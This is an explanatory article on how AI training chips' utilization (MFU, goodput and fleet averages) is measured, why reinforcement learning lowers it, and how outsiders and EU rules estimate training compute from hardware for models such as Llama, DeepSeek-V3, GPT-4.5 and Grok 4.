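Suppose a company owns 100,000 identical chips and trains its main model on 40,000 of them. The training steps run at 40% MFU. The run lasts 50 days, but failures, restarts and repeated steps take up five of them, so goodput is 90% and the run-level MFU is 36%. The table adds invented but plausible figures for the other chips.

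| Use | Chips | Average utilization | Contribution to fleet average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 40,000 | 36% | 14.4 |
| Small experiments | 20,000 | 20% | 4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 20,000 | 10% | 2.0 |
| Serving users | 10,000 | 8% | 0.8 |
| Idle or under repair | 10,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Whole fleet | 100,000 | | 21.2 |

The same company could truthfully report 40%, 36% or 21%. (MFU strictly applies only to training, so for chips that generate text the table counts the forward pass as the required work.)

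A fleet average can also change without any change to the training software. If the main run ends and its 40,000 chips sit idle while researchers study the results, this company's average falls from 21% to 7%.

Google's study of its TPU fleet, *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, splits the losses similarly. It multiplies together the share of time when jobs have all the chips they need, the share of that time that produces saved progress, and the programs' speed relative to an ideal.

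### Interruptions and goodput

Large runs stop often. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Another 47 interruptions were planned, for work such as maintenance. Meta still put its effective training time above 90%, so the 466 interruptions took up at most 130 hours in total, or an average of at most about 17 minutes each.

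ByteDance reported a similar result for MegaScale the same year. A production run on more than 10,000 GPUs lasted several weeks and restarted over 100 times, but its effective training time exceeded 90%. Software found the cause of a typical failure in under ten minutes, and the run took up to 15 more to regain the progress it had made before the crash.

Catching up is necessary because training software saves the model only at intervals, as checkpoints, and after a failure it goes back to the latest one. Frequent saving takes time, while infrequent saving means repeating more steps. Suppose each save pauses training for c minutes, saves are T minutes apart, a restart takes r minutes, and failures occur every M minutes on average. A failure typically falls halfway between two saves, so the lost share of time is roughly:

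lost share = c ÷ T + (T ÷ 2 + r) ÷ M

The interval that minimizes this is the square root of 2cM. With Llama 3's failure rate, M is about 186 minutes. If a save takes half a minute and a restart takes ten, the best interval is 14 minutes and the run loses about 13% of its time. With six times as many GPUs and the same failure rate per GPU, M drops to 31 minutes. The best interval is then under six minutes, and the run loses about half its time, mostly to restarts.

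In a 2026 paper on training with around 100,000 GPUs, Meta's engineers put effective training time at 44% when every failure stopped the whole run for ten minutes. They raised it to 80% by taking only the affected copy of the model offline while the other copies kept training, which reduced the stall to three minutes. If ten-minute stalls took up 56% of the time, the cluster was failing about every 18 minutes, more often than would be expected from Llama 3's failure rate.

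Clusters of around 10,000 chips now do better. In 2025, ByteDance reported 97% effective training time for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes a system that keeps training on the remaining TPUs after a local failure, which delays the run by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. The TPUs were computing for 93.4% of the run, but about 4.5% of the steps were repeats or rollbacks that engineers used to debug the model. If none of those steps count as progress, goodput was about 89%.

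The difference between Google's two percentages shows why companies' figures may not be comparable. One company may count all the time its chips spent executing steps, while another subtracts the time spent on steps it later discarded. Goodput also doesn't account for slow steps. A run that never crashes but whose chips wait for a straggler in every step can have a goodput of nearly 100% and a low MFU.

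The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21% in steady running and 18% over executed steps. For the full 21.9 days, Reflection's published information gives an MFU of about 13%, calculated by dividing the model FLOPs of pretraining by the FLOPs the cluster could have performed at peak over that time.

### Why reinforcement learning lowers the average

After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, software grades each attempt (called a rollout), and a training step makes the better attempts more likely. The training step resembles an ordinary one, but producing the rollouts often takes much longer, and it uses the chips' arithmetic circuits poorly.

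A model writes one token at a time, and the chips read its weights from memory again for every token. In BF16, each weight takes two bytes and requires two FLOPs per token, so the chips do one FLOP per byte when they write one answer at a time and 32 when they write 32 answers at once. An H100 needs about 295 FLOPs per byte to reach its peak, so writing 32 answers at once limits it to 11% of that peak. Training doesn't have this problem because all the tokens in the text already exist, and the chips can process thousands of them each time they read the weights.

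Writing 300 answers at once may not solve this, because each answer also needs its own memory. The chips store the attention keys and values of all earlier tokens and read them again for each new token. In Llama 3 70B, these take about a third of a megabyte per token, so an answer of 30,000 tokens needs nearly 10 gigabytes. With 32 such answers, the chips read 315 gigabytes of keys and values, plus 141 gigabytes of weights, to add one token to each answer. Including the attention work, they do about 15 FLOPs per byte read, which limits an H100 to about 5% of its peak.

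The chips also spend time waiting. In the simplest setup, they generate a batch of answers and then train on it, and training can't start until the longest answer is finished and graded. If most answers take two minutes and a few take ten, most of the chips have little to do for eight minutes. When a model is being trained to use tools, the chips also have to wait for the programs it runs. If a cluster spends 80% of its time generating text at 5% utilization and 20% training at 40%, its average utilization is 12%.

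In asynchronous reinforcement learning, some chips generate rollouts continuously while others train, so no chip has to wait for the longest rollout to finish. As a result, the trainer learns from rollouts that a slightly older version of the model generated. Memory still limits generation, and the trainer runs out of rollouts if too few chips are generating them.

This phase can now use more GPU-hours than pretraining. Reflection ran asynchronous reinforcement learning on 10,500 GB300s for four weeks and generated more than 100 million rollouts. If all those GPUs were in use throughout, the run took about 7.1 million GPU-hours, compared with 3.2 million for Beam's pretraining.

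The utilization was probably very low. Generating a token takes two FLOPs per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If rollouts averaged 100,000 tokens and the model trained once on each, 100 million rollouts would have required about 3% of the GPUs' peak BF16 capacity. Doubling the assumed length would double that figure, and the estimate leaves out attention, which can be substantial in long rollouts. Still, each rollout would have needed several times as much computation to match pretraining's 13%.

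The same memory limit applies to generating text for users, so a company's average utilization across its fleet can fall when it serves more people from the same chips, even though the chips are doing the work it bought them for.

### Averages from NVIDIA's clusters

NVIDIA has published fleet data from a cluster review in which training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks. Pedersen and colleagues, who describe the review, consider 35 to 50% healthy.

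That figure covers only the fifth of workloads that reported an MFU, and nobody knew the average for the remaining 80% of GPU-hours. The clusters' overall MFU would be 12% if those hours averaged 10%, and 24% if they averaged 25%. Teams that add MFU reporting probably also pay more attention to efficiency, which makes the lower overall figure more likely. But some of the unreported workloads may have been well-tuned jobs in software that had no FLOP formula.

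Fleet averages also depend on how jobs are weighted. The mean MFU of 25.1% for the 608 NVIDIA jobs discussed earlier gives a job on eight GPUs the same weight as one on 5,888. Weighting each job by its number of GPUs lowers the mean to about 23%. A proper fleet average would weight by GPU-hours, but the paper doesn't list how long each job ran.

A larger sample comes from chip counters, with measurements covering 54.8 million GPU-hours of language-model training and other work. General language-model training averaged 17.2% TFU, according to the summary at the top of NVIDIA's December 2026 post. The best-tuned runs reached 30 to 40%, and the summary describes lower values as normal for inference and for reinforcement learning with many rollouts. An AI model wrote the summary, and NVIDIA warns that such summaries can be incomplete, so the 17.2% is less certain than the figures in the paper.

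TFU counts recomputation and padding, so the MFU of the same jobs would probably be somewhat lower. The 20% and 17.2% figures describe training work, whereas an average over all of a company's chips would also have to include idle ones.

### The xAI memo

The 11% MFU reported for Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX had acquired in February 2026, comes from an internal memo by Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had just become xAI's president. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, from April 2026, quotes him as calling the training performance of the company's compute "embarrassingly low", but the story gives no percentage. Nicolls wanted a significant improvement within two months.

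The figure of around 11% for MFU in recent weeks comes from The Information, which cites one anonymous person who had seen the data in an internal memo. The Information credits Business Insider with reporting on the memo first. Nobody has published the memo, but Nicolls's quoted words are consistent with the figure.

Neither story explains whether xAI averaged over all of its roughly 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs or only those that were training. The Information attributes low utilization partly to "bursty" work, in which clusters are busy for a while and then quieter while researchers analyze results. The quieter periods would lower an average over the whole fleet but not the MFU within a step. Business Insider's reference to training performance suggests a narrower measure.

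The number format is unknown too. On H100s and H200s, 11% of the FP8 peak is 22% of the BF16 peak, which would be about the same as Beam's steady MFU. A mixture of chips also complicates the calculation. The research firm SemiAnalysis put xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1, at roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s. The GB200s are 13% of those chips but provide 27% of their combined BF16 peak. If xAI had used the H100's peak for every chip there, the true figure for a reported 11% would have been about 9%.

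The workload is just as unclear. According to Basenor's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, Musk wrote on 8 April that the company's newer data centre was training seven models at once, ranging from an image generator to a model with 10 trillion parameters. Average utilization across such different jobs is a poor guide to the utilization of any one of them.

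xAI's 11% MFU could mean that every GPU was working at 11% of its peak, or that about 28% of them were working at 40% while the rest sat idle, so it doesn't measure the share of GPUs in use. Some press reports compared the 11% with competitors' figures. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, takes it to mean that xAI was using the equivalent of 60,000 of its 550,000 GPUs, while Meta and Google got 43% and 46% from their fleets.

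Mujtaba gives no source for the 43% and 46%, but they match the MFU of Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs and of PaLM in 2022, and almost certainly come from those runs. Each figure describes a single tuned run, and the 43% is the best of the three values Meta reported for Llama 3. Adjusting it for an effective training time of 90% would give 39% for the whole run. Neither Meta nor Google appears to have published a fleet average, so the comparison is between a recent figure for an unknown mixture of work at xAI and older figures for the other two companies' best-tuned jobs.

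xAI's 11% also looks low against NVIDIA's clusters, which are a fairer comparison. It is a little over half the 20% from the two-week review and about two thirds of the 17.2% TFU. If xAI's figure covers only training jobs, its software or networks probably performed badly. If it covers every chip, including idle ones and those doing reinforcement learning, a competent company could have a similar average in a quiet month, as the example at the start of this section shows.

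The rival researcher mentioned earlier thought the figure was bad, and Nicolls presumably knew what it measured when he promised to improve it. But Nicolls had just taken over, and new managers have some reason to describe what they inherited as poor.

Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, summarizes a later Bloomberg story that xAI's teams struggled to use Colossus 1 with two other sites more than ten miles away. The causes included network delays, ageing network equipment and a mixture of chip generations. These problems increase exposed communication and create stragglers, so they could explain a low MFU in runs that used Colossus 1, but not necessarily in jobs that ran entirely at the newer site.

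SpaceX now rents out chips that its own researchers don't use. According to its stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at both Colossus sites, while xAI trains its Grok 5 model at the second. xAI may leave the rented chips out of its own average, which could raise its MFU even if its training software stayed the same.

Mujtaba mentions a target of 50% for xAI but gives no source or date. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that by November 2026, renting out AI compute brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and Musk had warned engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs. No later MFU figure for xAI appears to be public.

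## How do outsiders estimate training compute from hardware?

A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs that went into training it. If the developer doesn't publish this number, outsiders can estimate it by counting operations or from the hardware:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

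The first formula uses the usual six FLOPs per parameter per token. The second needs utilization averaged over the whole training time, including any crashes and restarts.

Operation counting needs only two numbers, but developers who keep their models secret usually disclose neither. The hardware formula needs the type of chip, the number of chips, the training time, the number format and the utilization. Outsiders have a better chance of finding the first few, because companies publicize their large clusters, journalists report chip orders, and satellites photograph the buildings. When xAI presented Grok 3 in 2025, it didn't disclose the model's architecture, parameter count, training data or training methods, but the size of its cluster was public, according to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

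Utilization is much harder to find than the number of chips or the training time. The research institute Epoch AI's database of 3,731 AI models lists the number of chips for 860, the training time for 558, and the MFU for only 63.

Some of those 63 values may not be measurements. The database's documentation uses Meta's Llama 2 70B as an example, with an MFU of 0.4191975017. Dividing 8.1 × 10^23 FLOPs by what the model's A100s could have done at peak in 1,720,320 GPU-hours gives the same ten digits. The 8.1 × 10^23 figure is about halfway between the two formulas' estimates of the model's training compute. The MFU therefore seems to have been calculated from the compute estimate, so it can't be used to check that estimate.

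### Epoch AI's rules

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of the documentation that explains the method, prefers operation counting whenever there is enough information, because hardware estimates usually rely on an assumed utilization. Its example of a hardware estimate is Image GPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days but not which number format it used. Epoch AI assumes 16-bit numbers, since a large company trained the model in 2020, and a utilization of 30%:

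2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOPs

The same example appears in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from January 2022. The two formulas haven't changed since then, but some of the rules for missing details have:

| Missing detail | 2022 guide | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 30% for language models, 40% for other networks | Estimate from similar models of the same period; 30–50% is typical of large runs |
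| Number format | FP32 if in doubt, 16-bit for large companies' models | Guess from the date and developer; usually FP32 before 2019 |
| Type of chip | Most common chip or average peak in that year's papers | Guess from the developer and the year |
| Training time | No rule | Use public information or compare with typical runs |
| Almost everything | No rule | Estimate from benchmark scores |

The number format affects only the peak FLOP/s used in the estimate. Epoch AI counts every FLOP equally, so 10^25 FLOPs in FP8 and 10^25 in BF16 are the same amount of training compute, even though the FP8 operations take less time.

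To estimate compute from benchmark scores, Epoch AI fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models with known training compute. It then uses the curves to estimate how much compute a model of unknown size would need to reach its scores. The estimate is too high if the developer has found a more efficient way to train, so Epoch AI sometimes fits the curves only to models about as efficient as Llama 3 or better. It also advises against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, since that would be circular.

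According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the confidence labels in its database have represented 90% confidence intervals since June 2024. "Confident" means that the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" means a factor of 10, and "speculative" a factor of 31. Each label describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size. An estimate can still be "confident" if only the utilization is unknown, but other missing details can lower the label. For example, MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained on one V100 for a week, but its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the tensor cores, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

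GPT-4, from 2023, is one of the speculative cases. Leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, according to the news site Transformer. At 30 to 50% of the A100's 16-bit peak, that would be 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOPs. The "speculative" label allows a much wider range than this because the leaked numbers could be wrong.

The typical range of 30 to 50% now looks too high for many models, since most MFUs that developers reported in 2026 are between 18 and 33%. In a newer analysis of spending by the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI assumes a utilization of 15 to 35% for pretraining and for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. It uses the H800's BF16 peak unless the developer says it trained in FP8. The analysis reverses the hardware formula, dividing a model's FLOPs by the peak and the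 utilization to get GPU-hours, then multiplying those by a rental price.

Epoch AI's data also give little basis for predicting how utilization will change. When it studied why training compute was growing, only 22 of the models had utilization estimates. Those estimates showed a slight upward trend, but the 2026 figures are lower.

### Llama and DeepSeek estimated both ways

A few developers publish enough data for outsiders to use both formulas. Dividing the operation count by the FLOPs the chips could have done at peak gives an implied utilization, which outsiders can compare with the reported MFU.

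Lockwood's *Llama 3.1* reports that Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion parameters times 15.6 trillion tokens is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, which matches the training budget Meta stated. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a fact sheet that covers all three model sizes, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At peak BF16 throughput, those hours would provide 1.1 × 10^26 FLOPs, so the implied utilization is 35%.

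The table repeats the calculation for four other models. It uses 15 trillion tokens for the two smaller Llama 3.1 models, because Meta's fact sheet gives only "15T+".

| Model | Operation count (FLOPs) | Million GPU-hours | FLOPs at full BF16 peak | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1.72 (A100) | 1.9 × 10^24 | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.46 (H100) | 5.2 × 10^24 | 14% |
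| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.0 (H100) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.84 (H100) | 1.1 × 10^26 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.664 (H800) | 9.5 × 10^24 | 35% |

Meta trained all three Llama 3.1 models on the same type of chip, but their implied utilization ranges from 14 to 35%. Attention, which the operation count leaves out, explains some of the difference. Including it at 8,192 tokens per sequence would raise the figures to about 18% for the 8B model, 29% for the 70B model and 38% for the 405B model. Meta also had less reason to tune the smaller runs, which used far fewer GPU-hours.

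The 2022 guide reports that the two formulas agreed to within a factor of 1.7 for the models Epoch AI tested. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the hardware formula with the guide's default utilization of 30% gives 1.6 × 10^24 FLOPs, which is 2.2 times the operation count.

### Why Llama's implied utilization is below its MFU

Meta reported an MFU of 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, including 41% for the stage that used 16,384 GPUs and sequences of 8,192 tokens. The implied MFU of 35% is lower for up to three reasons.

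Attention is probably one of them. In its benchmark instructions for this model, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 model FLOPs for one sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than six FLOPs per parameter per token. If Meta also counted attention in full, its 41% utilization would be about 38% without attention.

Goodput is another reason for the gap, because the GPU-hours include restarts and the reported MFU doesn't. Meta put goodput above 90%. Multiplying 38% by 90% gives 34%, so attention and goodput can account for the whole gap. If Meta left attention out of its MFU, then unless some of the GPU-hours went to something other than pretraining, goodput would have to be about 84%, which is lower than Meta reported.

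The reported GPU hours may include fine-tuning, because the fact sheet doesn't break them down. Meta describes them as the total GPU time required for training each model, and the sheet covers both the pretrained models and the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The operation count covers only the 15.6 trillion pretraining tokens, so any fine-tuning hours in the total would lower the implied utilization.

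Outsiders who had to estimate the GPU-hours could easily have undercounted them. Meta's list of interruptions covers 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or 21 million GPU-hours. The full 30.84 million would take 78 days on that many GPUs, so anyone who assumed the run lasted 54 days would have missed almost a third of the hours.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of peak

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million H800-hours for pretraining. These figures imply a utilization of 35% of the BF16 peak. DeepSeek measured 38.9% or 43.7%, depending on how much of the attention computation it counted.

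The whole difference comes from how attention is counted. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes a test in which each GPU sustained 385 trillion FLOP/s at 1,542 tokens per second, or 250 billion FLOPs per token with half of attention included. That is 12% more than the 222 billion given by six FLOPs per active parameter. Raising the implied utilization by the same 12% brings it to 38.9%.

The close match leaves no room for time lost to interruptions. DeepSeek reported a very stable run that never had to go back to an earlier version of the model. But the 2.664 million hours are exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 hours that DeepSeek gives per trillion tokens. The company may have calculated the total from the run's normal speed, in which case the total would leave out any interruptions.

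DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8, and its implied utilization against the FP8 peak is only 17%. An outsider who knew the GPU-hours and assumed 40% utilization would estimate 3.8 × 10^24 FLOPs using the BF16 peak, 15% more than the operation count. Using the FP8 peak, they would estimate 7.6 × 10^24, or 2.3 times the operation count. Epoch AI's newer utilization range of 15 to 35%, applied to the FP8 peak, gives 2.8 to 6.6 × 10^24 FLOPs. The operation count falls within this range, near the bottom.

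### GPT-4.5: a cluster seen from space

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its size or training data. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster and the duration of the final training run than about its FLOPs, so it estimated the run's cost directly from the number of GPUs, the days of training and the price of a GPU-hour. This method requires no assumption about utilization, because a rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle.

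Estimating training compute also requires the hardware's peak throughput and utilization. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for the cluster and the duration.

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 | Estimated from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and an outside estimate |
| Days | 90 | 165 | Estimated |
| Peak | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 989 trillion FLOP/s | Published, but BF16 is an assumption |
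| Utilization | 30% | 50% | Assumed from Epoch AI's typical range |
| Training compute | 0.9 × 10^26 | 7.1 × 10^26 | Calculated |

Cluster size and training duration are more uncertain than utilization. The high estimate has 4.6 times as many GPU-hours as the low one, but its utilization is only 1.7 times as high. The geometric means of the low and high values are about 63,000 GPUs and 122 days, or 185 million GPU-hours. At 40% utilization, that is 2.6 × 10^26 FLOPs.

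Epoch AI's lows and highs are 10th and 90th percentiles, and the true values are unlikely to be all low or all high. The range in the last row therefore overstates the uncertainty in these inputs. But it leaves out some possibilities, such as lower utilization or training in FP8. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published anything since then that would test the estimate.

### Grok 4: an estimate built on its predecessor

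Estimates for xAI's Grok 4, also released in 2025, start from its predecessor, Grok 3. Elon Musk said that pretraining Grok 3 took ten times as much compute as Grok 2, and Tom's Hardware reported that xAI used 100,000 H100s for it. *Grok 3 Scales Up* gives 200,000 GPUs instead. The larger number is probably the cluster's size after an expansion that Tom's Hardware expected xAI to use for its next model.

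Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on what was known about Grok 3's training and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. That would be 100,000 GPUs running for a little over 100 days. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the estimate is very uncertain.

Estimating cost and electricity use from GPU-hours requires no assumption about utilization. At around $2 per GPU-hour, the training cost about $490 million. For electricity, Epoch AI starts from the H100's maximum power draw of 700 watts, multiplies by 2.03 for the other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and takes three quarters of the result because GPUs rarely draw their maximum. Multiplied by the GPU-hours, this comes to about 310 gigawatt-hours.

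Grok 4's training compute is harder to estimate. At the full BF16 peak, 246 million H100-hours would provide 8.8 × 10^26 FLOPs, so 30 to 50% utilization gives 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26. Epoch AI's estimate is higher, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, which implies a utilization over those hours of 57% against the BF16 peak or 29% against the FP8 peak.

The 29% looks ordinary, but in either format each H100 would have had to average 565 trillion FLOP/s. Llama 3 405B reached 400 to 430 trillion in its main stage, and DeepSeek measured at most 432 trillion on its H800s, even with FP8. A dense model trained in FP8 might go faster, but xAI would have had to sustain this speed through every restart and every stage of training. More likely, Epoch AI's estimate of the FLOPs is too high or its estimate of the hours is too low. (It may have derived the two separately from xAI's statements.)

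No later disclosure settles the question. The 11% MFU in xAI's leaked memo would give 1.0 × 10^26 FLOPs if measured against the BF16 peak and 1.9 × 10^26 if measured against the FP8 peak, but it dates from the spring of 2026, long after xAI had trained Grok 4. It gives reason to doubt that xAI was unusually efficient, but it can't replace the missing MFU for Grok 4.

### What reinforcement learning adds

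DeepSeek-V3, trained in 2024, used 2.788 million GPU-hours. Only 5,000 of these, or 0.2%, came after pretraining and the extension to longer texts, so an outsider estimating its training compute could safely ignore them. But Reflection's Beam, from 2026, probably used more than twice as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

Operation counting then needs two more token counts, for generation (at two FLOPs per active parameter) and for training on the results (at six):

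training compute = active parameters × (6 × pretraining tokens + 2 × generated tokens + 6 × generated tokens used for training)

The last two counts can differ because a developer may discard some rollouts or train on others several times. If another model grades the rollouts, its FLOPs also count toward the total.

Developers rarely publish any of these counts. For Beam, the approximate number of rollouts is public, but the calculation also depends on their average length. The table assumes exactly 100 million rollouts and one round of training on each. Beam's pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs.

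| Average tokens per rollout (assumed) | Reinforcement learning (FLOPs) | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.4 × 10^24 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 56% |
| 200,000 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 112% |

Even though Beam's parameter count, pretraining token count and number of rollouts are public, its total training compute could be 3.7 to 7.1 × 10^24 FLOPs or more.

The hardware formula needs a separate utilization for each stage, because generation runs at a much lower one than training:

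training compute = peak FLOP/s per chip × (pretraining chip-seconds × pretraining MFU + reinforcement learning chip-seconds × its utilization)

An outsider who knew only that Beam took about 10.3 million GPU-hours for pretraining and reinforcement learning might apply pretraining's whole-run MFU of 13% to the total. This gives 1.1 × 10^25 FLOPs, about twice the operation count with rollouts of 100,000 tokens. The excess comes entirely from reinforcement learning, which at that length would have run at about 3% of peak instead of 13%.

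The same problem affects estimates for Grok 4. If half of its 246 million GPU-hours went to pretraining at 40% of the BF16 peak and half to reinforcement learning at 10%, average utilization would be 25% and the total would be 2.2 × 10^26 FLOPs, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate. These percentages are invented, but outsiders have no better ones.

Reinforcement learning also makes it risky to assume that a newer model used more compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It believes OpenAI got better returns from scaling up post-training, but couldn't yet scale it enough to match GPT-4.5's total compute.

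Outsiders also have to decide which training counts toward a model's compute. The totals in Epoch AI's database include the pretraining of any older model that a developer builds on. If a company releases a new product by doing more reinforcement learning on last year's pretrained model, the GPU-hours of the new work cover only part of that total. A closed developer may not say whether it reused an older model.

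## How much can a wrong utilization assumption distort an estimate?

The hardware formula multiplies its inputs, so an error in the assumed utilization changes the estimate by the same factor. Reflection's Beam averaged 18% utilization over its executed steps. An outsider who assumed 40% would overstate the compute in those steps by a factor of 2.2.

The error grows if the outsider uses the full length of the run. Beam's utilization was about 13% over the 21.9 days of pretraining. Multiplying 6,144 GPUs by 21.9 days and an assumed 40% of the BF16 peak gives 1.05 × 10^25 FLOPs. The parameter and token counts in the *Beam Model Technical Report* give 3.3 × 10^24, so the hardware estimate is too high by a factor of 3.1.

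If outsiders know only that utilization was between 15% and 55%, the safest assumption is about 29%, the geometric mean, which can be wrong by at most a factor of 1.9 in either direction. Assuming the ordinary midpoint, 35%, could overstate compute by a factor of 2.3, and assuming 40% could overstate it by a factor of 2.7.

### Combining several uncertain inputs

Outsiders are usually unsure of the number of chips and the length of the run as well. Suppose each of these is uncertain by a factor of 1.3, meaning that the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by 1.3 and the estimate multiplied by 1.3. Utilization is uncertain by a factor of 1.5. If all three errors reached their limits in the same direction, the result would be off by 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.5, or 2.5 times. Independent errors rarely do this, because some will be too high and others too low. The inputs multiply, so the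 logarithms of their errors add, and independent errors combine like this:

combined factor = exp √[(ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.5)²] ≈ 1.7

For an estimate of 10^25 FLOPs, the true value would then probably lie between 5.8 × 10^24 and 1.7 × 10^25. Utilization contributes more to this uncertainty than either of the other inputs, but knowing it exactly would only narrow the range to a factor of about 1.45 in either direction.

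In practice, errors are often related, and some offset each other. For example, utilization tends to fall as clusters grow, so an outsider who overestimates the cluster's size and accounts for this trend will assume too low a utilization. If those two errors have a correlation of −0.5, the combined factor shrinks to about 1.6.

The formula also assumes that each input is as likely to be too high as too low, but some common mistakes push the estimate in only one direction. Mistaking a company's whole fleet for the cluster used in one run always raises the estimate. For xAI's Grok 3, using the higher of the two published GPU counts would double it. Pairing an H100's FP8 peak with a utilization measured against BF16 peaks doubles the estimate again.

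If one such mistake doubles an estimate that is already uncertain by the ordinary factor of 1.7, the true value is probably between 29% and 87% of the estimate, so the estimate itself falls outside that range. Both mistakes together make it about four times too high, which exceeds even the factor of 3 that Epoch AI's "confident" label allows for.

### The European threshold in GPUs

Errors of this size matter most when legal obligations depend on the estimate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

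EU lawmakers amended the Act in May 2026, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The compute threshold seems unchanged, since *Beyond Training* (2026), a September paper on AI governance, still gives it as 10^25.

An H100 running at its full BF16 peak for 90 days would do 7.7 × 10^21 FLOPs. The table shows how many H100s a 90-day run needs to reach 10^25, and to reach the 10^26 that California and New York use:

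| Average utilization | H100s for 10^25 FLOPs | H100s for 10^26 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 20% | 6,500 | 65,000 |
| 40% | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| 55% | 2,360 | 23,600 |
| 100% (theoretical limit) | 1,300 | 13,000 |

A model trained on 4,000 H100s for 90 days passes the European threshold at any utilization above 32.5%. Developers commonly report utilization both above and below that level.

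### How the Commission tells providers to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give both formulas that outsiders use. In the hardware formula, utilization is the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" over the period of use. Providers may use either formula or another method if they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions.

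With that margin, a provider who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOPs may have used between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. Any reported figure between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 could have a true value on either side of the threshold. The margin is still too narrow for a provider to guess utilization. If a provider assumes 40% and knows the other inputs exactly, the estimate stays within the margin only if the true utilization is between 28 and 52%, a range that would exclude most of the runs that developers reported in 2026. Providers therefore need to measure utilization, or count operations instead.

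The European Commission doesn't require providers to count the compute used to recompute activations to save memory. The utilization in the formula should therefore be MFU, although the guidelines don't name it. A provider who used HFU after recomputing the whole forward pass would overstate compute by a third. That excess is 25% of the reported figure, so it would fit within the permitted margin if everything else were exact. The "GPU utilization" shown by standard monitoring tools would be a much worse choice.

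Every operation counts the same regardless of number format, including in FP8 training. For clusters with several kinds of chip, providers average the chips' peak throughput, weighted by the number of chips of each kind.

Under the guidelines, providers also generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and generating training data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. By the same reasoning, a developer should count the compute used to generate reinforcement learning rollouts, even ones it discards. Providers don't have to count evaluations, failed experiments or the training of separate reward models. A provider that multiplied all its chip-hours by an average utilization would include much of this exempt work.

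For large dense language models, the Commission accepts six FLOPs per parameter per token. A footnote defines "large" as having many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, so that attention adds little. But the formula for attention FLOPs given earlier shows that context length should be compared with the model's width, not its parameter count. Llama 3 405B easily meets the footnote's condition with sequences of 131,072 tokens, yet attention then adds 67% to the count, excluding the masked half. A provider who applied the footnote literally could miss 40% of the compute in a long-sequence stage.

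### The Commission's own 50% assumption

An annex to the guidelines estimates the compute of eight unnamed models with around a billion parameters. The Commission used these estimates to justify a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOPs, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Two of the eight estimates use the hardware formula and assume 50% utilization.

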